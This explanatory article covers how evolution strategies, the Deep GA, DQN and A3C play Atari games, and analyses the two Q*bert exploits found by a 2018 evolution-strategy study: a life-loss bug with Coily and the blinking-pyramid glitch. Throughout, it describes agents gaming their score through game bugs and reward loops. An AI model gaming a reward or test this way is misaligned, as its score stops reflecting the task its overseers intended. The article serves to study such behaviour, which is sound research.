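# Atari game exploits found by evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and deep reinforcement learning

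## How algorithms learn Atari games and what counts as an exploit

An Atari game exploit is behaviour that raises a program's score in an Atari 2600 game in a way the game's designers did not intend. Machine-learning researchers have used these games as a shared test since the early 2010s, so quite different learning algorithms have played the same games, and some have gained points in odd ways. The best-known case comes from *Back to Basics*, a 2018 paper in which Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter used an evolution strategy, an old and very simple search algorithm, to train players on eight games. One player used a bug in Q*bert, a game about jumping around a pyramid, to score nearly a million points.

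It is harder to say why one algorithm finds an exploit and another misses it. The cause may be how the algorithm searches, the training settings its users chose, or the game itself. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the program receives from the game, which numbers it changes afterwards, and by how much.

### What a program receives from the game

Most of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software introduced by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012). ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator that imitates the hardware of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The emulator runs the game code from the cartridges, typically 2 to 4 kilobytes each, with 128 bytes of working memory. It therefore reproduces any mistakes the programmers left in a game, and it can add mistakes of its own. ALE appeals to researchers mainly because it is fast, producing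 up to 6,000 frames a second compared with the console's 60.

A joystick with three positions on each axis and one button gives 18 possible actions. ALE tracks the score and usually gives the playing program (the agent) the change in score between consecutive frames as its reward. An episode is one play of the game, from reset to game over, and the agent's result is the plain sum of its rewards in that episode. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal.

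Agents rarely work from the raw picture, which is 160 pixels wide, 210 high and in colour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the standard preparation:

1. For each pixel, take the larger of its values in the current frame and the frame before. The console draws some objects only in every other frame, and this step removes the flicker.
2. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels.
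3. Stack the last four pictures prepared in this way, so that the direction in which things move is visible.

The agent chooses an action every four frames, and ALE repeats that action until the next choice. The agent therefore makes 15 decisions per second of play, each based on 28,224 grey values that span about a fifth of a second. A network without memory cannot use information about earlier events unless they left a trace on the screen.

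Frame skipping also makes counts of training data ambiguous. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) proposed calling the frames the emulator produces "game frames" and the quarter of them that the algorithm processes "training frames". Papers usually report game frames. Several experiments in this field ran for a billion game frames, or about 193 days of uninterrupted play.

Many games give the player several lives, and an episode normally lasts until the last one is gone. Some researchers instead end training episodes at the first lost life (life-loss termination). Chrabaszcz and colleagues let training episodes continue so that the agent could learn strategies that extend over more than one life. Most researchers also cap the length of an episode, because a few games can go on forever. Bellemare and colleagues noted that an agent can prolong Tennis indefinitely by never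 serving, and they set a cap of 18,000 frames, or five minutes. In training, Such and colleagues allowed 20,000 frames and Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed 25,000 steps, which would be almost 28 minutes if a step is one decision. An agent that has found a repeatable source of points will keep scoring until the episode reaches the cap, so huge scores from different experiments are hard to compare unless the caps are the same.

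The original games in ALE contain almost no chance. A game starts in the same state each time, and the same sequence of actions leads to the same result, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues built an algorithm that does this, the Brute, which stores the histories it has played and repeats the best of them. In Asterix and Space Invaders, it averaged about twice the score of DQN, a far more sophisticated method. Researchers have tried several remedies. With a no-op start, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before play begins, but the rest of the game remains as predictable as before. With sticky actions, the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one.

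Experiments in this field also repeat both training and evaluation. A training run produces one finished player from one random seed, and an evaluation rollout is one game played by that player. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three training runs per game and evaluated each player in 30 rollouts. Readers can learn much about a player from its 30 scores, but little about what the algorithm would find in another training run.

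### Evolution strategies

A policy is the rule that maps a stack of screens to a joystick action. Here the policy is always a neural network, and the algorithms learn by changing the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The network used by Chrabaszcz and colleagues has about 1.7 million parameters.

An evolution strategy (ES) keeps one list of parameters, written $\theta$, and improves it by trial. The version that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested dates from the 1970s, and they call it canonical ES. Each iteration has four steps:

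1. Make $\lambda$ altered copies of the current parameters, the offspring. Offspring $i$ has parameters $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the alteration.
2. Let every offspring play one episode and note its score.
3. Sort the offspring by score and keep the best $\mu$, the parents.
4. Move the parameters by a weighted mean of the parents' noise:

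$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{\mu} w_j \epsilon_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\log(\mu+0.5) - \log(j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{\mu}\left[\log(\mu+0.5) - \log(k)\right]}$$

Here $j = 1$ is the best offspring. The experiments used 798 offspring, because one of the 400 processors tested the current parameters and the other 399 ran two offspring each. The best 50 offspring served as parents, and the other 748 had no influence. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had tried six values between 10 and 400 for the number of parents, and found that the best choice differed from game to game. With 50 parents, the formula gives the best offspring about 8.2% of the weight, the fiftieth about 0.02%, and the top ten together slightly more than half.

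An invented example with two parameters, four offspring and two parents shows the arithmetic. The current parameters are (1.0, 2.0) and $\sigma$ is 0.1.

| Offspring | Noise | Parameters tried | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, −0.5) | (1.10, 1.95) | 300 | 0.196 |
| B | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0.92, 2.04) | 100 | 0 |
| C | (0.2, 1.5) | (1.02, 2.15) | 900 | 0.804 |
| D | (−1.2, −1.0) | (0.88, 1.90) | 150 | 0 |

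C and A become parents. The weighted mean of their noise is 0.804 × 0.2 + 0.196 × 1.0 = 0.357 for the first parameter and 0.804 × 1.5 − 0.196 × 0.5 = 1.108 for the second. Multiplying these means by 0.1 and adding the results to the old parameter values gives the new values, (1.036, 2.111).

If C had happened to trigger a bug and scored 900,000, the new parameters would be the same, because the calculation uses only the order of the scores. The new parameters, (1.036, 2.111), are close to C's, but no offspring has played with them yet, so it won't be clear until the next iteration whether they can still trigger the bug.

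Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), at the company OpenAI, had revived interest in such methods a year earlier with *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Their version, OpenAI ES, draws on all the offspring. It aims to raise the average score of the whole cloud of policies around $\theta$, and it estimates the direction in which that average climbs fastest (the gradient). In its simplest form the update is

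$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $F_i$ is the score of offspring $i$, $n$ the number of offspring and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Noise that led to a high score pulls the parameters strongly in its own direction, and noise that led to a low score pulls weakly.

Salimans and colleagues made two changes to this formula that matter in practice. They test noise in mirrored pairs, playing one episode with $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$ and one with $\theta_t - \sigma\epsilon_i$, which makes the estimate less erratic. They also replace scores with ranks. In the version that Chrabaszcz and colleagues re-implemented, ranks run from 0 up to nearly 1, and the estimate, written out by pairs, is

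$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\lambda/2}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)\epsilon_i$$

If the plus version ranks at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.2, the pair contributes 0.7 times its noise. A pair with equal ranks contributes nothing, however good its scores. A standard optimiser such as Adam then turns $g$ into a step, and a further term shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

Salimans and colleagues used ranks to remove the influence of outliers and make the search less likely to settle early on a poor solution. The first offspring to find a high-scoring bug is such an outlier. Both evolution strategies rank it first but ignore how far its score exceeds the others.

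They also capped the length of training episodes so that a few long games would not hold up the other processors. They adjusted the cap during training, for example to twice the average episode length at the time, while Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

In either version, exploration comes from the noise in the parameters. Each offspring keeps the same noise throughout an episode, so any quirk the noise produces, such as jumping left near an edge, recurs whenever the same situation arises. Salimans and colleagues found early on that randomly altered networks often pressed one button regardless of the screen. They fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network against a fixed sample of screens and makes the policy more sensitive to small differences in the picture. Canonical ES also uses this method.

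### The Deep GA

A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of parameter lists and has no central one. Such and colleagues, at Uber AI Labs, wanted to know how far an extremely plain version would get with a network of more than four million parameters. Their Deep GA starts from 1,000 random networks and then repeats this cycle:

1. Every network plays an episode, and its total score is its fitness.
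2. The 20 best become parents, and the rest drop out (truncation selection).
3. To make each member of the next generation, the algorithm picks one of the 20 at random and adds noise to its parameters: $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\sigma = 0.002$.
4. One network, the elite, goes through to the next generation unaltered. To choose it, the algorithm has the ten best play 30 further episodes each and takes the highest average.

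Many genetic algorithms also mix the parameters of two parents, a step called crossover. Such and colleagues left it out for simplicity, so each network in a late generation descends from a single random ancestor through a chain of small random changes.

In the invented example, again with two parents, the Deep GA would keep C's parameters, (1.02, 2.15), unchanged and make altered copies of C and A. It would never compute (1.036, 2.111). A successful policy survives intact if it does well in the 30 extra episodes. A network whose trick works only from certain starting positions can become a parent after one lucky game but may then fail to become the elite. Exploration again comes from parameter noise that stays constant during an episode, but here the noise accumulates over generations in each line of descent.

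### DQN and A3C

Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms use only the total score at the end of the game, while the deep reinforcement learning methods learn from individual rewards during the game.

DQN, short for deep Q-network, learns to predict. For each action $a$ in a state $s$ (a stack of screens), the network outputs a value $q(s,a,\theta)$, its estimate of the future reward if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. To play, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Machado and colleagues give the update as

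$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a}\tilde q(S_{t+1},a,\theta_t) - q(S_t,A_t,\theta_t)\right]\nabla_{\theta}\, q(S_t,A_t,\theta_t)$$

The bracket holds the prediction error. Suppose the network's value for a jump to the left is 2.0, the jump brings a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has a value of 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the error is 1.97, and the update adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the value of that jump. The tilde marks a second copy of the network, which the algorithm updates only occasionally so that the target does not shift with every correction.

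To explore, the agent picks a random action with a small probability and otherwise takes the one it predicts is best, a rule called ε-greedy. It also stores its past moves. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the method, every update uses a random sample of them, so the network can learn from the same surprising reward more than once. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) point out in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward directly changes the value of only the action immediately before it. It takes many more updates to change the values of the earlier actions that led to the reward.

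That paper's own method, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), adjusts the policy directly. Its network has two outputs: a probability $\pi(a|s;\theta)$ for every action, and an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward the present state promises. After a handful of actions the algorithm compares what happened with what it had expected. The difference is the advantage,

$$A = \left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1}\right] + \gamma^{k}V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

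which adds up the $k$ rewards actually received and the promise of the state in which the agent ended, then subtracts the promise of the state from which it began. The policy parameters move in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi(a_t|s_t;\theta)\,A + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta}H(\pi(s_t;\theta))$$

The first term makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. The second term rewards the agent for higher $H$, the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. Mnih and colleagues added the second term because policies otherwise tended to settle too early on mediocre behavior.

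A3C explores by choosing each action at random according to the probabilities it has assigned to the actions. It also runs many copies of the agent at once, each in its own copy of the game, and the agents are likely to be in different places at any moment. A2C, which appears in several later comparisons, is the same except that its copies update in step.

DQN and A2C randomize individual decisions. A DQN agent that jumps off its usual path by chance will probably return to it at the next decision, whereas an ES offspring that tends to jump there will do it again. The methods also weight rewards differently. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99 when they trained A2C for *An Atari Model Zoo*, a public collection of trained Atari players. A point that arrives 100 decisions later, after roughly seven seconds of play, then has 37% of the weight of an immediate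 one. The evolutionary methods weight every point in the episode equally. DQN also clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1 during training, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose not to do.

### Exploits, clever play and local optima

Reports of strange Atari behaviour tend to mix four things, which are easier to tell apart using an invented game. In the game, a miner walks through a cave and collects gems worth 10 points each while a bat chases him. A door at the far end is worth 500 points and leads to the next cave.

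If the bat touches the miner in the same frame that he touches the door, the game awards the 500 points again and again and never moves on. An agent learns to reach the door at that moment. This is a **bug exploit** because it depends on a programming error in the game or the emulator.

One kind of exploit is **an unintended strategy within the rules**. Gems reappear whenever the miner leaves the screen and returns. An agent steps back and forth across the edge, collecting the same gem until the episode ends, and never goes near the door. The code works as written, but the programmer didn't intend the game to be played this way.

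**A clever intended strategy.** An agent lures the bat into a side tunnel, doubles back and walks to the door undisturbed. The designer included the tunnel for this purpose. The manoeuvre may look as odd as the previous two to someone who has never played the game.

An agent can get stuck in a local optimum where it collects the three gems nearest the entrance and then stands still until the bat arrives. If it walks slightly further, it meets the bat sooner and loses a gem. Reaching the door would take a completely different route.

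An exploit is any behaviour that raises the score in a way the designers did not intend. This definition covers both the door trick and the gem at the screen's edge. A bug exploit depends on a programming error. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, though much better policies exist.

Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis and Double Dunk an agent that never acts did better than agents that had learned, because it essentially did not play and so lost no points. This strategy involves no bug, but it is not how the games were designed to be played. The clearest demonstration of a local optimum is a maze that Such and colleagues used alongside the Atari games. A robot earns more reward the closer it gets to the goal in a straight line, but the straight line leads into a dead end. The Deep GA, OpenAI ES, DQN and A2C all failed to reach the goal. A variant of the genetic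 algorithm that ignored the reward and searched only for new behaviour reached it, which proves that a far better policy existed.

Seaquest is less clear-cut. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that most of their ES runs ended with a submarine that dives to the sea floor, shoots left and right, and dies when its oxygen runs out. Better policies certainly exist, since Such and colleagues list scores of 5,861 for DQN and 1,390 for OpenAI ES. Training curves that stayed flat for long periods suggest that no small change would improve the diving policy, but nobody can check every direction in a space of 1.7 million parameters, and what counts as small depends on the algorithm's step size. Such and colleagues suggest that a genetic algorithm may jump over a dip in performance that would stop a gradient-following method.

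The boundary between an unintended strategy and clever play is the hardest to draw because it depends on what the designers intended. In Alien, one of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained picks up an item that makes it invincible, then waits where the enemies appear and collects points for each new arrival. The designers put the item there to help the player kill enemies, but they may or may not have foreseen this tactic. In Breakout, the best agent from the same study opens a hole at one side of the wall and sends the ball through it to score many points in a short time. Reinforcement-learning agents had found that strategy before, and it could equally be called clever play or a loophole.

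In practice, researchers judge whether something is a bug by what they see on the screen, even though the answer lies in the code. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute their million points in Q*bert to an in-game bug, but say in the same passage that they do not know why the game behaves as it does.

A behaviour can be both an exploit and a local optimum. It is an exploit if the game's designer did not intend it, and a local optimum if no similar policy scores higher. The miner's routine at the edge of the screen is an exploit. It is also a local optimum if every small change to it would earn fewer gems and a faster route through many caves would earn more.

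## The two Q*bert exploits found by an evolution strategy

Both exploits occur in the Atari 2600 version of Q*bert, which Parker Brothers released in 1983 as a simplified copy of the arcade game. According to Arcade History's *Q\*bert [Model PB5360]*, Dave Hampton programmed the console version, which has a pyramid of six rows instead of seven and lacks three of the arcade game's enemies.

### Rules and points

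The player's character, a small orange creature, hops diagonally around a pyramid of 21 cubes and changes the colour of the cubes it lands on. When all the cubes have the target colour, the round ends and a new pyramid appears. According to Parker Brothers' *Q bert 1988 Atari 2600 instruction manual* (1983), the player starts with four lives and loses one by hopping off the pyramid or running into a dangerous enemy. In the first four rounds, a cube reaches its target colour after one landing. In later levels, a cube needs two landings, or changes back if the character lands on it again after it is finished. The game needs few joystick positions, and its ALE documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Qbert*, lists six actions for the agent instead of the full 18.

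Red and purple balls roll down the pyramid and squash the character if they hit it. A purple ball that reaches the bottom hatches into Coily, a snake that chases the character from cube to cube. The manual gives only one way to get rid of him, which uses the discs that float beside the pyramid. When the character hops onto a disc, it flies back to the top, and if Coily is close behind, he jumps too and falls into space.

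| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| A cube gets its target colour | 25 |
| Catching the green ball, which freezes the enemies for a moment | 100 |
| Catching Sam, who changes cubes back | 300 |
| Luring Coily off the pyramid | 500 |
| Completing a round | 3,100 |

Completing a first round without extras therefore earns 21 × 25 + 3,100 = 3,625 points, 86% of them from the completion bonus. The player gets an extra life after the first five rounds and another every four rounds after that. The manual lists no extra lives for points.

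### The 2018 experiment

Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose eight games, from simple ones such as Pong and Breakout to complex ones such as Q*bert and Alien. On each game they trained three players with canonical ES and three with OpenAI ES, which they had to re-implement because OpenAI had not released its code for Atari. Each run used 400 processors for 10 hours. They call this "5 hours", because 800 processors would have needed half the time. They also saved every player after two hours or a billion frames, whichever came first, and call this stage "1 hour".

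The table gives each player's mean Q*bert score and standard deviation over 30 evaluation games, which had no-op starts and a cap of 25,000 steps.

| | Canonical ES, 1 hour | Canonical ES, 5 hours | OpenAI ES, 1 hour | OpenAI ES, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 8,275 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle run | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 | 1,400 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst run | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 1,250 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

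Chrabaszcz and colleagues sorted the runs by score at each stage, so a row may not follow the same run over time. After one hour, no run averaged more than 8,275. After five hours, one canonical run was far ahead of the rest, while the second-best averaged only about 4,000 points more than the best OpenAI ES run. One canonical run finished at 5,137, below every canonical score after one hour, so at least one had become worse. The original OpenAI ES of Salimans and colleagues had scored 147.5. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to their fixed cap on episode length.

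The large score came from one of three training runs. None of the three OpenAI ES runs scored nearly as high, but that is weak evidence that the algorithms differ. If each run of either algorithm had a one-in-three chance of finding the exploit, all three runs would still miss it about 30% of the time.

Most players scored exactly the same in all 30 evaluation games. Players always take the action with the highest network output, so their games can differ only in the number of no-ops at the start, which allows at most 31 different games per player. For the best canonical player, this initial delay changed the score by almost a million points.

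### Jumping off with Coily

In the first exploit, the agent collects some points and then stops working on the first pyramid. It lets Coily come close, then jumps off the edge. Coily follows and dies, the agent gets the points for killing him, and it repeats the cycle.

A player with four lives should be able to make this jump only four times. In their February 2018 preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent loses a life with every jump but earns enough points for killing Coily to gain a new one. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* repeated this explanation. In the July 2018 conference version, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote instead that the game, for some unknown reason, does not count the jump as a lost life, and that this turned out to be a known bug.

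The manual supports the second explanation. Players earn extra lives by completing rounds, the first after round five. This agent never completes round one, so it can't earn an extra life however many snakes die.

Atari players also describe the bug this way. The Atari Compendium, a website that collects bugs and hidden features in Atari games, credits the basic trick to a player named Tom E. Swingle. If the character jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind, it does not lose a life, and the player can score over 100,000 without leaving the first pyramid. FujiSkunk, a user of the Atari forum AtariAge, gave the same account in a thread started by mckafka99 (2018). Coily has to land on the top cube just as the character leaves it. The character appears to die, but the death does not count, and FujiSkunk says the trick works every time.

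The Compendium lists the agent's version as a separate glitch because it starts from a different cube, on the left side near the top, where the agent jumps off to the left. So the agent may have found a new place to do the trick, but players already knew the essential part of it.

If the game awarded extra lives for points, the agent would be using an unintended strategy within the rules, replacing each life it lost while gaining points. Since the game instead fails to register a death, the agent is exploiting a bug. The manual, the players and the researchers' own correction all support this classification.

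Neither version of the paper reports which training run produced the behaviour or how many points it earned. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained canonical players with five other parent counts, so the agent might not be one of the three in the table. At 500 points a fall, a score of 100,000 takes 200 falls. To reach that in 25,000 steps, the agent would have to lure a new Coily over the edge every 125 steps, or about every eight seconds if a step is one decision.

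Completing the first round would earn as many points as seven falls. It would also lead to faster enemies, and an agent that is good at falling may be bad at everything else. A small change that makes it colour cubes instead could easily lower its score. If small changes do lower the score, the behaviour is a local optimum as well as an exploit, but nobody has tested this.

The cartridge has other sources of unlimited points. FujiSkunk described a second trick in which the player lures Coily to the top and then hops down across the gap that divides the pyramid. Coily sometimes jumps to his death instead of following. Another user in the thread claimed that players can score endless points by passing Coily and other enemies in mid-air. The Compendium confirms that a well-timed jump carries the character through Coily or a red ball, and that dying is difficult once a player has mastered the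 timing.

### The blinking pyramid

The agent seems to play terribly at the start of the second exploit. A user called Atariboy described the researchers' video in another AtariAge thread, started by LS650 (2018). The agent quickly loses three lives by jumping off the bottom row, then completes the first pyramid with its last life. The game deducts no points for lost lives.

The cubes then begin to blink and no enemies appear, whereas normally the game would add the bonus and start round two. The agent keeps hopping, apparently at random, and the score climbs close to a million by the time the episode reaches its cap. A player completing first-level rounds normally would need about 270 of them to reach the same score, and the game has only 20 rounds before it starts repeating the last level.

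The bug doesn't always work. The preprint by Chrabaszcz and colleagues reports that the same network got a low score in 22 of its 30 evaluation games. The paper does not list the 30 scores, but the mean, the standard deviation and this count are enough for a good estimate. Suppose that all eight successful games brought the same score $H$ and all 22 others the same score $L$. Then

$$\frac{8H + 22L}{30} = 263{,}242, \qquad (H-L)\sqrt{\frac{8}{30}\cdot\frac{22}{30}} = 433{,}050$$

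The square root is 0.442, so by the second equation $H$ and $L$ differ by about 979,000 points. The first equation then gives 981,000 for a successful game and 2,100 for an unsuccessful one. If the standard deviation was computed by dividing by 29 instead of 30, as some software does, the results are 969,000 and 6,500.

The scores within each group probably varied a little, but the estimate cannot be far too low. All 30 scores add up to about 7.9 million, so even if the 22 unsuccessful games had scored nothing, the eight successful ones would have averaged only 987,000. The figures also fit the count of eight, because nine equally successful games would require negative scores in the rest. A score between 2,100 and 6,500 is roughly what a player would get by completing little more than the first round, which is worth 3,625 points, or by dying shortly before completing it.

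The mean of 263,242 therefore does not represent any game the agent played. The median would be even less informative about the exploit. Because 22 of the 30 scores were low, it would be a few thousand points, and the player would look worse than the canonical player, which averaged 16,673.

The statistical test in the paper has a similar weakness. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared players with the Mann-Whitney test, which measures how often a score from one group beats a score from the other, but not by how much. The best OpenAI ES player scored 12,775 in every game. If all 22 unsuccessful games of the canonical player fell below that, as the estimate suggests, the canonical player would win only 240 of the 900 possible pairings and rank as the weaker of the two, despite its record score. That ranking is reasonable as a measure of reliability, but anyone looking for exploits needs the highest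 scores or the full list.

The record score also depended on the cap on episode length. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the score of nearly a million as the result "for our episode time limit". A score of 975,000 over 25,000 steps is 39 points per step. If a step is one decision, the agent earned about 585 points a second on average, more than a player gets for killing Coily. The rate during the glitch must have been higher, because the agent first had to complete the pyramid.

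### How the score can exceed the counter

The Compendium notes that the game's score counter restarts from zero at 100,000. This is puzzling because ALE normally calculates rewards from changes in the score. If it used only the counter's five digits, a step from 99,990 to 90, for example, would produce a reward of −99,900. Each rollover would cancel almost everything the agent had earned since the previous one. An episode's total reward would therefore always stay below 100,000, as would the mean over 30 episodes.

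The reported mean of 263,242 is therefore possible only if the software counted beyond five digits. It may have read a sixth digit that the game keeps in memory without displaying, or it may have corrected for rollovers. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not explain which. With a sixth digit, the count could reach 999,999 before restarting from zero. The successful games ended just below that, so a longer episode might have produced a lower recorded score even though the agent kept collecting points.

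The exact score mattered little for training, since both evolution strategies use only the ranking of the scores. But a program that reset the total at every rollover could have kept the algorithm from selecting the exploit, because an offspring with a million points might have received a final score of a few hundred.

### From the emulator to the console

When the preprint appeared, several Atari players suspected the emulator. Atariboy thought faulty emulation was a more likely explanation than a bug nobody had seen in the original game, and compared the behavior with errors he had seen on modern replicas of the console. Another user, R.Cade, tried to move the character after completing the level but could not. In mckafka99's thread, the user stephena added that ALE ran an old version of the Stella emulator.

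On 28 March 2018, about four weeks after the discussion began, a user called gsampson35 wrote in the same thread that he had found the bug. A few days later, he said he had reproduced it on his own console and posted a video on YouTube. By his account, a player has to follow the agent's pattern, pause for a split second when the level ends, and then move, after which the character is confined to the bottom two rows.

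The Atari Compendium supports his account and credits a Glen Sampson, presumably the same person, among those who worked on the glitch. On both a real cartridge and Stella, players who repeated the moves without the slight pause before the first jump got an empty pyramid, but then a red Coily appeared and the next round began normally. The Compendium attributes the agent's different result to the pause.

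It also describes how to move around in the glitched round. The character can climb higher if it jumps while the cube under it is blue. It can return to the normal game by taking the remaining disc at the lower left. If it reaches the top, a black Coily appears, the graphics around the top of the pyramid become garbled, and the round resets.

The conference version by Chrabaszcz and colleagues links to a reproduction on the original console too. This is good evidence against an emulator error, because a fault in an old version of Stella would not cause the same behavior on a 1983 cartridge in an Atari 2600.

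The importance of the pause may also explain why the agent succeeded in only eight of 30 games. An extra no-op at the start can shift the enemies relative to the agent's moves, so the network receives slightly different images and the agent may jump a moment too early or too late. Nobody has published a comparison of the successful and unsuccessful games that would confirm this.

### A theory of the cause

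A user called ChildOfCv posted the most detailed explanation in July 2020, in the thread that LS650 had opened. According to the post, one of the console's 128 bytes of memory, at hexadecimal address D0, holds the timer for the bonus at the end of a level. The bytes directly before it hold the horizontal positions of falling objects, one for each row of the pyramid from the second row down. If the game stored a position for a seventh row, which does not exist, it would overwrite the timer.

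ChildOfCv's account of how Coily could get there has five steps:

1. The game moves Coily with a counter that runs down from 14. At 7 it chooses his next cube, one step closer to the character. At 0 it puts him there.
2. The end of a level sets this counter to 32, which makes Coily pause. Catching the green ball has a similar effect.
3. If the game has already chosen a cube when this happens, the counter passes 7 a second time. The game then adds another step to the first, and Coily moves two cubes at once.
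4. In the agent's pattern, the level ends with the character in the bottom row and Coily just above. A double step would take Coily past row six into row seven.
5. From there, the game keeps writing his horizontal position to the bonus timer. The timer never reaches zero, so the level never ends.

The theory explains several details in the video. Coily disappears because row seven lies outside the pyramid. He cannot return because the game has no vertical position for that row and so cannot calculate which direction the character is in. His hopping sound continues because the game plays it when choosing a direction, not when he moves. The large score also makes sense if the game keeps adding bonus points while the timer runs.

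The theory may also explain the pause, although ChildOfCv does not discuss it. Coily takes the extra step down only if the character is still below him when the game chooses for the second time. Jumping up too soon could change that choice. It is less clear why a red Coily later ends the round in some attempts, or why a black one appears at the top of the pyramid.

The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. ChildOfCv called it "just a theory" and had not yet reproduced the bug on a system that displays the memory. He ended his post by asking for a saved game state in which the bug is active. If he is right, address D0 in that state should keep receiving Coily's horizontal position and never reach zero. No one in the thread replied with a saved state, and the Compendium describes the glitch without giving a cause.

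### Whether anyone knew about the bug

The conference paper calls the blinking pyramid a "previously unknown bug". When the preprint came out, Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* used the same description, and the BBC wrote that no human player was believed to have discovered either of the agent's tricks. That belief was wrong in substance about the jump with Coily, since players already had their own version.

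A user called Mr SQL, however, wrote on 1 March 2018 that he had once seen the blinking pyramid on real hardware but did not know how he had triggered it. FujiSkunk posted a more detailed recollection the next day in the thread by mckafka99. He used to push the joystick while the game was adding the bonus, so that he could move as soon as the next level began. Sometimes his character jumped off the bottom of the pyramid instead, and the next level then started in a very different colour. He could never make this happen consistently, but it happened often enough to convince him that it was a bug in the game.

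FujiSkunk was fairly sure that Coily had to be on the pyramid at the end of the level. ChildOfCv's theory, which came more than two years later, also requires this. The agreement makes FujiSkunk's memory more credible, though he posted it after seeing reports of the agent and may have been influenced by them. Another user in his thread had played the game a great deal and never seen the bug.

FujiSkunk also says that he always died before he could exploit the glitch and never noticed any extra points, so his account fits a narrower claim of novelty. Players had probably triggered the bug by accident, but no known record from before 2018 describes it or shows anyone using it to score. The agent produced the first documented sequence of moves that scored with it, and human players then worked out why it sometimes failed.

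The best-known expert comment comes from Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version of Q*bert. He told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" but that he didn't expect the arcade machine to behave the same way. He also said he was not familiar with the console version's code, so his surprise doesn't show what the makers of the cartridge knew. Neither the BBC nor Silicon UK quotes Hampton, who programmed it.

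## The view that the search method decides which exploits are found

Chrabaszcz and colleagues took the million-point Q*bert game as a sign of a general difference between evolution strategies and reinforcement learning. They wrote that evolution strategies get stuck in poor solutions on some games, but on others "they learn to exploit the environment and perform much better". On this view, any program that plays Q*bert could find the same bug, and its search method decides whether it does.

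Most of the reasoning behind this view comes from two earlier papers. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk and found that their evolution strategy sometimes produced robots that walked sideways or backwards. They never saw such gaits with TRPO, a policy-gradient method, and concluded that the two methods explore in qualitatively different ways. Such and colleagues argued that following a gradient is sometimes worse than trying many nearby policies and keeping the best. The mechanisms described in these papers should also apply to exploits, although neither paper is about them.

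### Noise in parameters and noise in actions

Suppose an exploit requires one particular sequence of 20 joystick actions. A Q*bert agent has six actions, so there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possible sequences. A billion game frames contain 250 million decisions. Even if every decision began a new attempt, an agent acting at random would have about a one in 15 million chance of playing the right sequence.

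That figure makes action noise look worse than it is, because a trained agent rarely acts at random. Suppose a DQN agent picks a random action 10% of the time and otherwise does what its network prefers. Its chance of playing the sequence depends on how many of the 20 actions the network does not yet prefer:

| Actions the network does not yet prefer | Chance of playing the whole sequence |
|---|---|
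| 0 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 310 |
| 3 | 1 in 950,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | 1 in 3.7 × 10³⁵ |

Parameter noise doesn't make an arbitrary sequence likely either. From a given start, an altered network plays one sequence, so 798 offspring try at most 798 of them. The advantage of parameter noise is in finding sequences that follow a pattern. Such and colleagues call this temporally extended exploration and give two reasons why it helps. An altered network keeps the same changes for the whole episode, so the final score shows whether the resulting behavior works. It also tends to act alike in different situations, for example by always going up. An agent acting at random is no more likely to press one button 20 times in a row than to play any other sequence of that length, but the first randomly altered networks of Salimans and colleagues did it so often that it became a problem.

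The jump with Coily suits this kind of search because one change to the network can make the character jump whenever the snake is close, and a single episode tests that behavior many times. But the jump earns 500 points almost immediately, so DQN or A2C would also have a clear signal to learn from after one lucky jump.

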